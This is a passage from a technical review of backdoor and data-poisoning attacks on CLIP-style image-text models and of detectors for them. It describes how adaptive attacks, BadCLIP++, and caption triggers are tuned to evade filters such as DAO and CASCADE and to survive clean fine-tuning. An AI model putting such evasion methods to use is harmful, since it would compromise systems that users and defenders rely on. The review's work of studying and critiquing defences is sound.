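Huang and colleagues tested one adaptive attack on their detectors, and gave the attacker control of the training. The attacker adds the SLOF score of each poisoned image to the ordinary loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}} + \mathrm{SLOF}(x'), \qquad x' \text{ poisoned}
$$

Training with the penalty made poisoned images slightly easier to detect, although it should have pushed them towards regions about as dense as those around their neighbours. With the patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, SLOF's AUROC rose from 99.86% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 17.00% to 15.94%.

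Huang and colleagues explain that a poisoned image can imitate the density of clean images only within a particular neighbourhood. The detector draws its reference batch at random, so the attacker would have to prepare for every combination of pairs that might appear in it. They argue that this is computationally infeasible with millions of pairs.

The attacker needs a low score only in typical batches, not in every possible batch as this explanation assumes. In CLIP training, too, the loss on a pair depends on the other pairs in its batch, and training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible batches, yet the embeddings work well among pairs that never shared a batch. A penalty averaged over many random batches could in principle generalise similarly.

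The attacker in this test had few chances to train the model to escape detection. About 230 poisoned images in 30 passes make 6,900 appearances. With batches of 1,024 pairs, only about one training step in ten included a poisoned image and therefore the penalty. An attacker who actually controlled the training could put poisoned images in every batch or give the penalty more weight.

The explanation also covers only why the penalty might fail, not why detection improved. One possibility is that the penalty applies only to triggered images, so the encoder has to recognise the trigger to reduce it, and training strengthens the feature that makes those images detectable. The improvement could also be due to chance. At 99.86%, a poisoned image ranks behind about 3,200 clean ones on average, which leaves little room for improvement, and the ordinary patch attack also reached 100% at a poisoning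 rate of 0.1%. A single pair of training runs is not enough to distinguish a real effect of the penalty from variation between runs.

The trigger and poisoning rate also favoured the detector. With ResNet-50, the patch is among the easiest attacks to find. Using either the clean-label attack or a vision transformer would have been a harder test. For the clean-label attack, SLOF already flags 11% of clean pairs to catch 95% of the poison.

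Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who poisons data would not realistically control training, but they conclude that their method is robust to attackers who try to minimise outlier scores. Their test shows only that one penalty failed to hide one trigger at one poisoning rate. It leaves open whether an attacker who controls only the data could choose pictures and a trigger that end up in a crowded part of the embedding space.

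### Three adaptive attacks on CASCADE

Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE against attackers who control only data, which is closer to the threat a defender faces. These attackers know both stages of the detector and try to weaken each one.

The first stage looks for captions that fit their images unusually badly. To evade it, the attacker uses a public CLIP model to optimise a faint trigger that moves any picture's embedding towards the average embedding of the target's captions. A street scene with a banana caption then appears less mismatched. The optimisation discourages changing any pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255.

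The attacker varies the wording of the captions to evade the second stage, which looks for captions that resemble those of the worst-matched pairs. One version of the attack keeps the usual template captions, another paraphrases them, and a third replaces them with independently written descriptions of the target.

| Attack | AUROC | Clean pairs flagged at full recall | Attack success without CASCADE | Attack success after CASCADE |
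|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine ordinary attacks | 0.9867 | 5.79% | 80.37% | 0.12% |
| Optimised trigger, template captions | 0.9577 | 8.76% | 90.26% | 8.49% |
| Optimised trigger, paraphrased captions | 0.9475 | 10.99% | 82.43% | 9.60% |
| Optimised trigger, free descriptions | 0.9385 | 11.38% | 78.69% | 11.03% |

Chen and colleagues describe the decline in AUROC as small, at 0.029 to 0.048, but their baseline is an average that includes two attacks CASCADE already detected poorly. CASCADE's AUROC on the other seven was 0.9999. The ordinary blend attack is a fairer comparison because it also makes a faint change across the whole picture. On average, a poisoned pair in that attack ranks behind about 330 of CC3M's 3.3 million pairs, compared with about 200,000 for the optimised trigger with free descriptions.

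The two detection measures together reveal more than either does alone. With free descriptions, a poisoned pair ranks behind 6.15% of clean pairs on average, and even the best-hidden one ranks behind only 11.38%. Let $f$ be the share of poisoned pairs that a defender could catch while flagging no more than 1% of clean pairs. These pairs rank behind at most 1% of the clean data, and the rest behind at most 11.38%, so

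$$
0.0615 \le 0.01f + 0.1138(1-f)
\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad
f \le 0.50
$$

A defender who could lose no more than 1% of the clean data would miss at least half of the poisoned pairs. This attack moves most of its pairs down the ranking, whereas the ordinary attacks hide only a few well and leave many obvious.

Varying the captions also weakens the attack. Without any filter, success fell from 90.26% with templates to 78.69% with free descriptions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a less consistent signal, since descriptions often mention features that several categories share, such as the fur of cats and dogs. The 11.6-point loss against an undefended model outweighs the 2.5-point gain against a defended one, unless the attacker expects CASCADE.

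Some of the remaining 8% to 11% may not come from a backdoor. The attacker optimised the trigger to push images towards the target in a public encoder, and such a trigger can mislead even a model that was not trained on poisoned data. Measuring this effect would require testing the trigger on a model trained only on clean data, and Chen and colleagues report no such test.

They suspect that CASCADE withstood the attack because its first stage compares each caption with one predicted by a separate captioning network. The trigger brings images closer to the target's captions in CLIP's space, but does not necessarily change the network's predictions to match. If so, the attack did not target an important part of the detector. The captioning network is public, so an attacker who knows the detector could design the trigger to account for it. The experiments therefore measure resistance to an attacker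 who targets the two signals indirectly, which is likely easier than resisting one who targets CASCADE's actual scores.

CASCADE's stated limitations include attacks that adjust the poison during training. An attacker who controls only the data can rarely do this, because the defender usually collects the pairs before training starts.

### Triggers that already resemble the target

The hardest attack in CASCADE's evaluation was BadCLIP, a non-adaptive attack that Siyuan Liang and co-authors presented at CVPR in 2024, two years before CASCADE appeared. An ordinary attack uses a patch such as a checkerboard, which a clean encoder doesn't associate with the target, "banana", so training has to create the whole link. BadCLIP instead optimises the patch on an existing CLIP model, so that pictures carrying it already lie closer to the target's captions and to real pictures of the target. The poisoned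 picture partly matches its false caption from the start, so training has to change the model less.

BadCLIP weakens both mismatch and isolation. On this attack, CASCADE has an AUROC of 0.9358 and a false positive rate of 15.44% at full recall, both worse than in any of the three adaptive tests. CLIPScore did worse, with a false positive rate of 64.77%. For DAO, Chen and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.9424 and a false positive rate of 8.68%. These values are consistent with each other, but they come from the same table as DAO's entries for the patch and blend attacks, which are not.

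BadCLIP's pairs were harder to detect than those of the adaptive attacks, but filtering with CASCADE reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 0.26%, while the adaptive attacks still succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not comment on this. The cut-offs may have differed, or BadCLIP may need more of its pairs to survive filtering.

BadCLIP also survives CleanCLIP, a defense that fine-tunes the model on clean pairs. Its success rate afterward was 89.60%, compared with at most 22% for the other eight attacks in that study. The model embeds triggered images close to real banana pictures, so fine-tuning that preserves its knowledge of bananas tends to preserve the backdoor too.

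*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) develops the attack further. The trigger looks like a small QR code, which a reviewer might take for part of a poster or package. Each poisoned caption keeps its original text and gains a phrase about the target, so it still partly describes the picture. This reduces the mismatch between image and caption and makes the poisoned captions less alike. In the *TraceGuard* experiments described earlier, CLIPScore caught only 26% of this attack's poisoned pairs.

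The attack also optimises the trigger so that, in an existing model's embeddings, triggered images form a tight cluster with its centre moved towards that of real target images. Tightness alone should not defeat the neighbourhood scores. With 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, a reference batch of 2,048 contains about six, too few to make up all 16 nearest neighbours. The cluster's position matters more, because triggered images that sit among real pictures of bananas and other fruit should have neighbourhoods like those of ordinary fruit pictures. But the detector uses embeddings from a model trained on the poisoned data, which may place the triggered images elsewhere.

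Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. Write $g_b$ for the gradient of the loss on triggered images and $g_c$ for the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data, the change in the backdoor loss satisfies

$$
\Delta\mathcal{L}_b \le -\eta\, g_b\cdot g_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2\lVert g_c\rVert^2
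$$

where $\kappa$ limits how sharply the loss curves. They prove that $g_b\cdot g_c$ is not negative if the triggered images lie close enough to real target images. When it is positive and the step is small, the first term outweighs the second, and training on clean data reinforces the backdoor. When it is exactly zero, only the second term remains, so the bound permits slow forgetting. In their experiments, after CleanCLIP fine-tuning on the captioned photographs of COCO, the attack still succeeded in 96.6% of triggered searches, counting only the top result. The figure was 58.9% for BadCLIP and below 3% for every other attack they tested.

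BadCLIP++ appears to be the only attack published in 2026 that was tested against DAO. Liang and colleagues list DAO among 19 defences and report that the attack's success rate stayed above 99.90% under all of them. This figure is weak evidence about detection because it does not show how many poisoned pairs DAO flagged or at what false positive rate. Eight of the 19 defences only flag a finished model or an incoming image, so the attack's success rate is an odd way to judge them.

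It is also unclear how far the claim applies to an attacker who controls only data. Liang and colleagues consider both kinds of attacker, but their standard settings add extra loss terms during poisoned training, which only someone running the training can do. They also start from OpenAI's pretrained ResNet-50 model, whereas Huang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The claim is a strong reason for defenders to test DAO on this attack under their own training conditions, but it does not show that DAO would fail under those conditions.

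As of early October 2026, no outside group appears to have published an attack tested against CASCADE, which had been public for about two months.

### Triggers in the caption

An attacker can also avoid an image detector by leaving the images unaltered and placing the trigger in the text, as in *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The attacker pairs ordinary pictures of the target, boats in the main experiments, with captions that describe other subjects and include a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger. The trained model then tends to return boats for any search that includes the trigger, regardless of the rest of the query.

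The attacker controls only data and does not know the victim's architecture or training settings. Yao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on one million pairs from CC3M. For the word trigger, they made 100 poisoned pairs (0.01%) from 20 boat pictures with five captions each. They measured how often a boat picture came first in a triggered search. Without an attack, this happened 0.38% of the time.

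| Defence | Word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| CleanCLIP | 90.7% | 86.6% |
| RoCLIP | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| SafeCLIP | 29.7% | 61.0% |

These rates depended partly on the choice of captions. The attacker selects captions whose background details fit the subject they describe and uses a text generator to produce more like them. With randomly chosen captions, the word trigger reached only 72.1% and the sentence trigger 64.4%.

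Yao and colleagues did not test a neighbourhood detector, but one would probably perform poorly against this attack. Such detectors score only images, and an unaltered boat picture should lie near other boat pictures and get an ordinary score. The text encoder can learn the false rule by moving triggered captions towards boat pictures without moving the pictures themselves. A defender could apply the same formulas to the caption embeddings, which the program already computes, but it is unknown whether triggered captions are isolated enough to stand out.

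The other two regularities partly remain. The captions still describe something other than a boat, so a clean encoder should detect a mismatch. This may be why SafeCLIP, which separates pairs by how well they match, reduced the word trigger's success by more than two thirds. Captions that share a whole sentence should also resemble one another, which might help CASCADE's second stage. A single rare word in captions about many subjects would leave a much weaker pattern.

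In return, the attack can be used in fewer situations. The trigger works only in a text query, so searches without it return normal results, and adding it to a photograph has no effect. The attacker must also control captions, which rules out poisoning through expired image domains.

Yao and colleagues also tested a version without a trigger, which pairs one chosen picture with 35 false captions. It worked for 23 of 24 pictures when no defence was used and for 17 of 24 against RoCLIP. This version should be easier for an image detector to find because it has the same structure as Huang and colleagues' targeted poisoning, which DAO detected with an AUROC of 99.96%.

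Yao and colleagues suggest using language models to search for unnatural captions as a defence. This could be hard, because in their own measurements the generated captions had a perplexity of 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. A filter that removed the least fluent text would therefore discard mostly clean captions. Yao and colleagues also suggest checking whether the picture supports each detail in its caption, which addresses the remaining mismatch more directly.

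### Filtering and robust training in theory

If attackers can evade filters, a defender might hope to skip detection and use a training method that tolerates poison. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) examines how the two approaches are related for classifiers that learn from labelled examples, some of which carry a trigger and a wrong label.

Backdoor filtering means removing enough poisoned examples that training on the rest produces a classifier that is accurate and resists the trigger. Robust generalisation means producing such a classifier from the poisoned data by any method. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, the two problems are nearly equivalent, so an efficient solution to one can be used to build an efficient solution to the other.

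In that setting, an attacker who could defeat every efficient filter would also defeat every efficient robust training method. The theorem does not guarantee that filtering or robust training is possible for a given dataset. It also does not concern any particular detector, so DAO could fail on an attack that another filter catches. A filter can succeed without finding every poisoned example.

Huang and colleagues cite the theorem in support of filtering and describe its assumptions as mild. The theorem does not directly cover CLIP, which learns from captions instead of fixed labels and whose loss on each pair depends on the rest of the batch. Even for classifiers, the near-equivalence concerns which algorithms can exist, so it does not imply that today's filters and robust training methods fail on the same attacks. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, they often did not. For example, targeted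 poisoning succeeded against RoCLIP and SafeCLIP but failed completely after filtering with DAO.

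## Checking a finished model or its inputs when the training data is unavailable

Filtering and robust training both require the training data, which most users of CLIP never see because they download a trained encoder or send images to one that someone else runs. Users who have the model's weights can instead check it for a backdoor, and those who receive images from strangers can check each image for a trigger.

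If a check on a finished model raises a false alarm, the user loses one usable model. A check on inputs runs on every image, so with a million images a day and a false positive rate of 1%, it rejects about 10,000 harmless images daily, even if the model has no backdoor.

### Searching an image encoder for a trigger

Scanners for classifiers, such as Neural Cleanse, try each label in turn as the possible target, but an encoder has no labels. Scanning a classifier built on top of the encoder works only if the classifier's labels include the attacker's target. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, planted a backdoor whose target was an image of the digit "one", then trained three classifiers on the encoder. Neural Cleanse gave the digit classifier an anomaly score of 2.18, just above its cut-off of 2. The classifiers for traffic signs and everyday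 objects scored 1.49 and 1.23, so Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in both.

Their own method, DECREE, needs no target. It relies on the similarity that Carlini and Terzis had measured among triggered images. In one backdoored encoder, random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

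DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes unrelated pictures look alike to the encoder. Write $x'_p$ for image $p$ with the pattern blended in through a mask $m$, as in the birthday-cake search. With $f$ for the image encoder and $N$ images in a batch, the search solves

$$
\min \lVert m\rVert_1
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99
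$$

If the resulting mask is smaller than 10% of the largest possible one, DECREE flags the encoder.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It caught 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. For encoders derived from OpenAI's CLIP, it caught 69 of 72 and raised no false alarms in 24 tests. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

The researchers kept only backdoored encoders whose attacks worked well, so these were strong examples. In the model that Carlini and Terzis poisoned through its data, triggered images were less alike, so the attacker's own trigger would not meet the 0.99 requirement and DECREE would have to find a stronger pattern. An attacker who controls training can also penalise this similarity. In the one test of this, the recovered mask grew to 14% and the backdoor escaped detection, but attack success on one downstream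 task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

Feng and colleagues warn that DECREE may miss triggers that cover the whole image. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) offers some evidence against this. It reports that triggers recovered from backdoored CLIP models, including models with blended, periodic and warp triggers, were about ten times smaller than the one recovered from the clean model. That clean model was the original pretrained model, and comparing against it alone does not show how often DECREE would flag other clean models.

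### Token similarity in the text encoder

DECREE cannot find triggers in text, such as the rare words that Yao and colleagues planted in captions. A gradient search is harder in text because a prompt consists of separate words, which can't be changed gradually the way pixel values can. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET, which avoids this difficulty by searching for a vector instead of a word. AMDET checks a text encoder that an untrusted party has fine-tuned.

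A text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an embedding for each. In a backdoored encoder, a trigger makes the embeddings of all the tokens in a prompt unusually similar. For a prompt with $N$ tokens and token embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$, the statistic is

$$
\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(e_i,e_j)
$$

Triggered prompts typically scored around 0.8, clearly higher than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues trace this to attention, through which each token draws information from earlier ones. In an ordinary prompt, most attention goes to a marker at the start, which in their analysis contributes little content. In a triggered prompt, most attention goes to the trigger, and its content then dominates every token.

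AMDET works in four steps:

1. Collect about 4,000 ordinary prompts and insert the same adjustable vector $v$ after the opening marker of each.
2. Adjust $v$ to raise the similarity among the tokens of each prompt. Two further terms push the prompt's embedding away from its original value and away from the embedding that a trusted model gives the same altered prompt.
3. Check the result on test prompts. The token similarity must exceed 0.8 in at least 99% of them, and the prompt's embedding must have a negative cosine similarity with the original in at least 95%.
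4. Measure how the loss curves around $v$ in two directions. If at least 80% of the curvature values are positive, the surface resembles a smooth bowl, and AMDET flags the model.

Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean fine-tuned models based on CLIP and two related designs, LongCLIP and SigLIP. The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long. Wang and colleagues report precision and recall but no false alarm rate. The last column of the table gives a rate calculated from those figures, assuming 300 clean models in each of the six settings.

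| Base model | Target of the text trigger | Backdoored models caught | Precision | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 91.7% | 87.3% | 13% |
| CLIP | Image | 90.7% | 87.7% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | Text | 98.0% | 88.3% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | Image | 94.7% | 87.9% | 13% |
| SigLIP | Text | 79.7% | 100% | 0% |
| SigLIP | Image | 78.7% | 100% | 0% |

The precision figures apply when half the models are backdoored. If only 1 in 100 downloaded CLIP models had a backdoor, about 6.5% of the flagged models would be backdoored. The false alarm rate could also be higher than 13%. In Wang and colleagues' tests of individual settings, the full method on CLIP had a precision of 75.7% and a recall of 97.3%. If those tests used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the method would have flagged about 31% of the clean ones.

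AMDET's results depend on comparing the suspect model with a trusted one, usually the official release it descends from. Without the loss term for this comparison, AMDET caught none of the backdoored models. This limits its use against poisoned pretraining data, because a backdoor already in the official release would affect both models in the same way, and the comparison would miss it.

In an adaptive test, attackers who controlled training added a penalty on token similarity. AMDET still caught at least 96% of their models, and the attacks worked at least 97.5% of the time. How much the penalty reduced the similarity is unclear, so the countermeasure may have been weak. The study also did not include a model poisoned only through its captions, as in *ToxicTextCLIP*.

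### Backdoors in learned prompts

A model can have a backdoor even if both encoders are clean. Companies with little data can adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves the encoders unchanged and learns better prompts for a fixed set of categories. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a small network adjusts the prompts based on each image's embedding. A dishonest service provider can train this network to respond to a trigger by moving the target category's text embedding towards the image's embedding. The trigger hardly changes the image's own embedding, so DECREE cannot detect the backdoor.

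This threat differs from poisoned pretraining data because the provider controls the tuning process, and the original web pairs may all be clean. The study includes an attack named BadCLIP, which is unrelated to the BadCLIP attack on which CASCADE did worst.

CLIP-Inspector needs the model's weights, a list of categories and about 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of them. For each category $c$, it searches for one faint perturbation $\delta$ that makes all these images match $c$. Write $s_k(x)$ for the similarity of image $x$ to category $k$. The search maximises the average lead of $c$ over its closest rival:

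$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}s_k(x+\delta)\right],
\qquad |\delta|\le \frac{4}{255}\ \text{at every pixel}
$$

After 32 steps, CLIP-Inspector records how often the perturbation works on other images and the average loss during the search. A backdoored model has already learned to associate a trigger with its target category, so that category should have both a high success rate and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector expresses both figures in standard deviations from the average over all categories, subtracts the loss figure from the success figure, standardises the result again and flags the model if any category scores at least 2.

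For a backdoored model trained on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the perturbation for the true target category worked on 94.7% of images, compared with 28.5% for the next most successful category. In the clean version of the model, no category's perturbation worked on more than 34% of images.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 10 clean and 40 backdoored models across ten datasets and four attacks. It detected 38 of the backdoored models (95%) and wrongly flagged one clean model (10%). With only ten clean models, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.3% to about 45%. CLIP-Inspector's AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor. Those two scanners look for triggers that change few pixels, which suits a patch but not a faint change across the whole picture.

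The published cut-off does not explain why there were so few false alarms. If the scores of 50 categories in a clean model were normally distributed, the highest would exceed 2 about 68% of the time. Jindal and colleagues mention in their supplement that a score is invalid if the recovered perturbation works on fewer than half of the images. That condition would exclude every category of the clean Caltech101 model and may explain why the detector flagged so few clean models.

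The same condition affects the adaptive test, in which an attacker retrained the models to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close approximations. This retraining reduced average attack success from 99% to 64%. Jindal and colleagues count 8 of these 10 models as detected. They exclude one because its perturbation worked on only 31.0% of images, but they count another whose perturbation worked on 31.5%. Applying the rule consistently gives 7 out of 10.

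CLIP-Inspector also identified the target in all three CLIP models tested with poisoned image encoders and no learned prompts. This is the study's closest test to poisoned pretraining, but the attacker fine-tuned the encoders, and three models is a very small sample.

A scan of 50 categories took less than an hour on one A100 GPU. The time should grow in proportion to the number of categories, so scanning all 1,000 ImageNet categories could take most of a day. In the experiments, the scanned categories always included the true target. With a general-purpose CLIP model, an attacker can choose any caption as the target, so there is no fixed list to scan, and the defender can only find targets they think to include.

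The recovered perturbation also helps repair a model. When Jindal and colleagues added it to correctly labelled pictures and tuned the models on them, average attack success fell from 84.4% to 6.1% with almost no change in accuracy. Tuning on clean pictures alone left attack success at 64.6%.

### Testing an incoming image with different captions

Someone who uses CLIP through another company's service may not have access to the weights, which all of these scans require. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) introduced BDetCLIP, which needs only the embeddings of images and texts. It tests each incoming image by measuring how much the image's similarity to a text changes when the wording of the text changes.

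The defender first asks a language model such as GPT-4 to write two kinds of text for each category, one that describes the category accurately and one that mixes it with random words. BDetCLIP then measures how much an image's similarity to the text changes between the two versions. An ordinary picture of a dog might have a similarity of 0.30 with an accurate description of dogs and 0.20 with the version containing random words. If the trigger has replaced most of the information about the dog, the similarities might be 0.18 and 0.17. BDetCLIP flags images with an unusually small difference.

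The defender can compute the text embeddings once and reuse them, so each new image requires little more than computing its own embedding. According to *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*, BDetCLIP detects triggered images more accurately and faster than earlier methods. Those methods mostly used only the image side of the model, so they are a fairly weak comparison for a method that also uses text.

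*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (ICLR 2026) builds on a related pattern. A clean picture of a banana matches "a photo of a banana" and other captions with the same meaning, while a triggered picture matches the predicted caption but not the wider group of paraphrases. This is probably because the model learned the trigger from a narrow set of captions but learned what bananas look like from many different ones.

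If that is the reason, an attacker could weaken the pattern by varying the captions, as in the adaptive attacks on CASCADE. Triggers that resemble the target, as in the BadCLIP attack by Liang and co-authors, may also be harder to detect this way, because the triggered images should match many descriptions of the target. Both points are inferences from how the attacks work rather than measured results.

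### Comparing CLIP's labels with a segmentation model

Another way to check an image is to use a second model to identify what it contains. Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, use FastSAM, a segmentation model that outlines the objects in a picture. Because FastSAM is separate from CLIP, it should not share CLIP's backdoor.

Suppose someone has added a coloured patch to a photograph of a boat on a river, and the backdoor's target is "umbrella". The check proceeds as follows:

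1. The poisoned CLIP model lists the objects that best match the picture, such as umbrella, boat, river and water.
2. FastSAM tries to locate each of these objects. It finds the boat, the river and the water but no umbrella.
3. CLIP labels each region that FastSAM found, using only that part of the picture.
4. The program removes from CLIP's original list everything that FastSAM located or that CLIP recognised in a separate region. "Umbrella" remains and becomes a suspected target.

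The result, which Hossain and colleagues call a list of triggers, contains names of objects. These names point to the target and the affected pictures, but not to the patch.

They added the patch to 500 or 1,000 images from CC3M and from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and the method detected 87.4% to 90.1% of them. The test used one visible patch and one target. The method did better when the patch was in the bottom right corner than when its position was random. It could miss a patch inside the outline of a real object, because CLIP would then label that region "umbrella" as well, and the program would remove the word from the list.

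Hossain and colleagues do not report how often the method flags clean images, which could be a serious weakness. CLIP also names absent objects by mistake, and the poisoned model trained on CC3M had a clean accuracy of only 19% on ImageNet. FastSAM can also cause false alarms if it misses an object that CLIP correctly named. A single unmatched word is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The same unmatched word across many unrelated pictures is better evidence, but the defender can only see that pattern after receiving a number of triggered images.

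FastSAM takes about 40 milliseconds per image, compared with about 2 seconds for the original Segment Anything model. Hossain and colleagues also used the results to choose 100,000 clean pairs for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on them reduced the patch attack's success rate from 99.9% to 9.7%, only slightly better than CleanCLIP with the same number of pairs.

### Access, cost and likely failures

Which check to use depends mostly on what the user can access. The table includes both failures that researchers have measured and failures that follow from a method's design.

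| Method | Access required | Computing cost | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Image encoder's weights and some images | 15–20 seconds for a small encoder | Text triggers, backdoors that group triggered images loosely |
| AMDET | Text encoder's weights, 4,000 prompts and a trusted earlier model | About 6 minutes | Image triggers, backdoors already in the trusted model |
| CLIP-Inspector | All weights, 1,000 images and a list of categories | Under an hour for 50 categories | Targets missing from the list, categories that the model confuses |
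| BDetCLIP | Embeddings of images and texts | One image embedding per input, once the texts are ready | Triggers that match many descriptions of the target |
| Segmentation check | CLIP's embeddings, a list of object names and a segmentation model | About 40 milliseconds of segmentation per image | Patches inside an object's outline, clean images that CLIP mislabels |

A user who scans a model before deployment can reject a bad one before it does any harm, and needs to run the scan only once. Input checks can only react when an attacker uses the trigger, and they don't help with images already stored unchecked in a search index.

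### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Both kinds of check assume that clean models lack the pattern they look for. Wang and colleagues found a counterexample in OpenAI's official CLIP. Their search produced a vector that overrode the rest of the prompt in the text encoder, much as a planted trigger does. When they loaded the vector into an image generator that uses this encoder, it produced nearly the same picture regardless of the prompt.

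AMDET's curvature test is meant to exclude such cases. Wang and colleagues argue that training explicitly optimises a planted trigger, which creates a smooth bowl in the loss, while in a clean model the search finds a vulnerable point by chance. This argument is incomplete because AMDET finds the vector through the same search in both kinds of model, and any search that fully converges should end near a minimum, where the surface is also bowl-shaped. The difference in curvature is therefore better treated as an observation about the tested models than as a general law. The implied false alarm rate of 13% on CLIP suggests that the test fails to exclude many natural cases.

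In image models, a recovered trigger's success rate is poor evidence of a backdoor unless the trigger's size is also known. In the clean Caltech101 model from the *CLIP-Inspector* study, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger that worked on 99.6% of images, about as often as the triggers it recovered from backdoored models. But its mask was large, equivalent to about a fifth of the picture. The same limitation applies to the birthday-cake pattern that Huang and colleagues recovered from an OpenCLIP model.

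Such a false alarm matters only if someone could exploit the shortcut. The vector in OpenAI's text encoder does not correspond to any known word, so an attacker who can only type a prompt may be unable to use it. But anyone who finds a pattern that works when pasted onto a photograph can use it, so a user has reason to avoid that model even if nobody planted the pattern.
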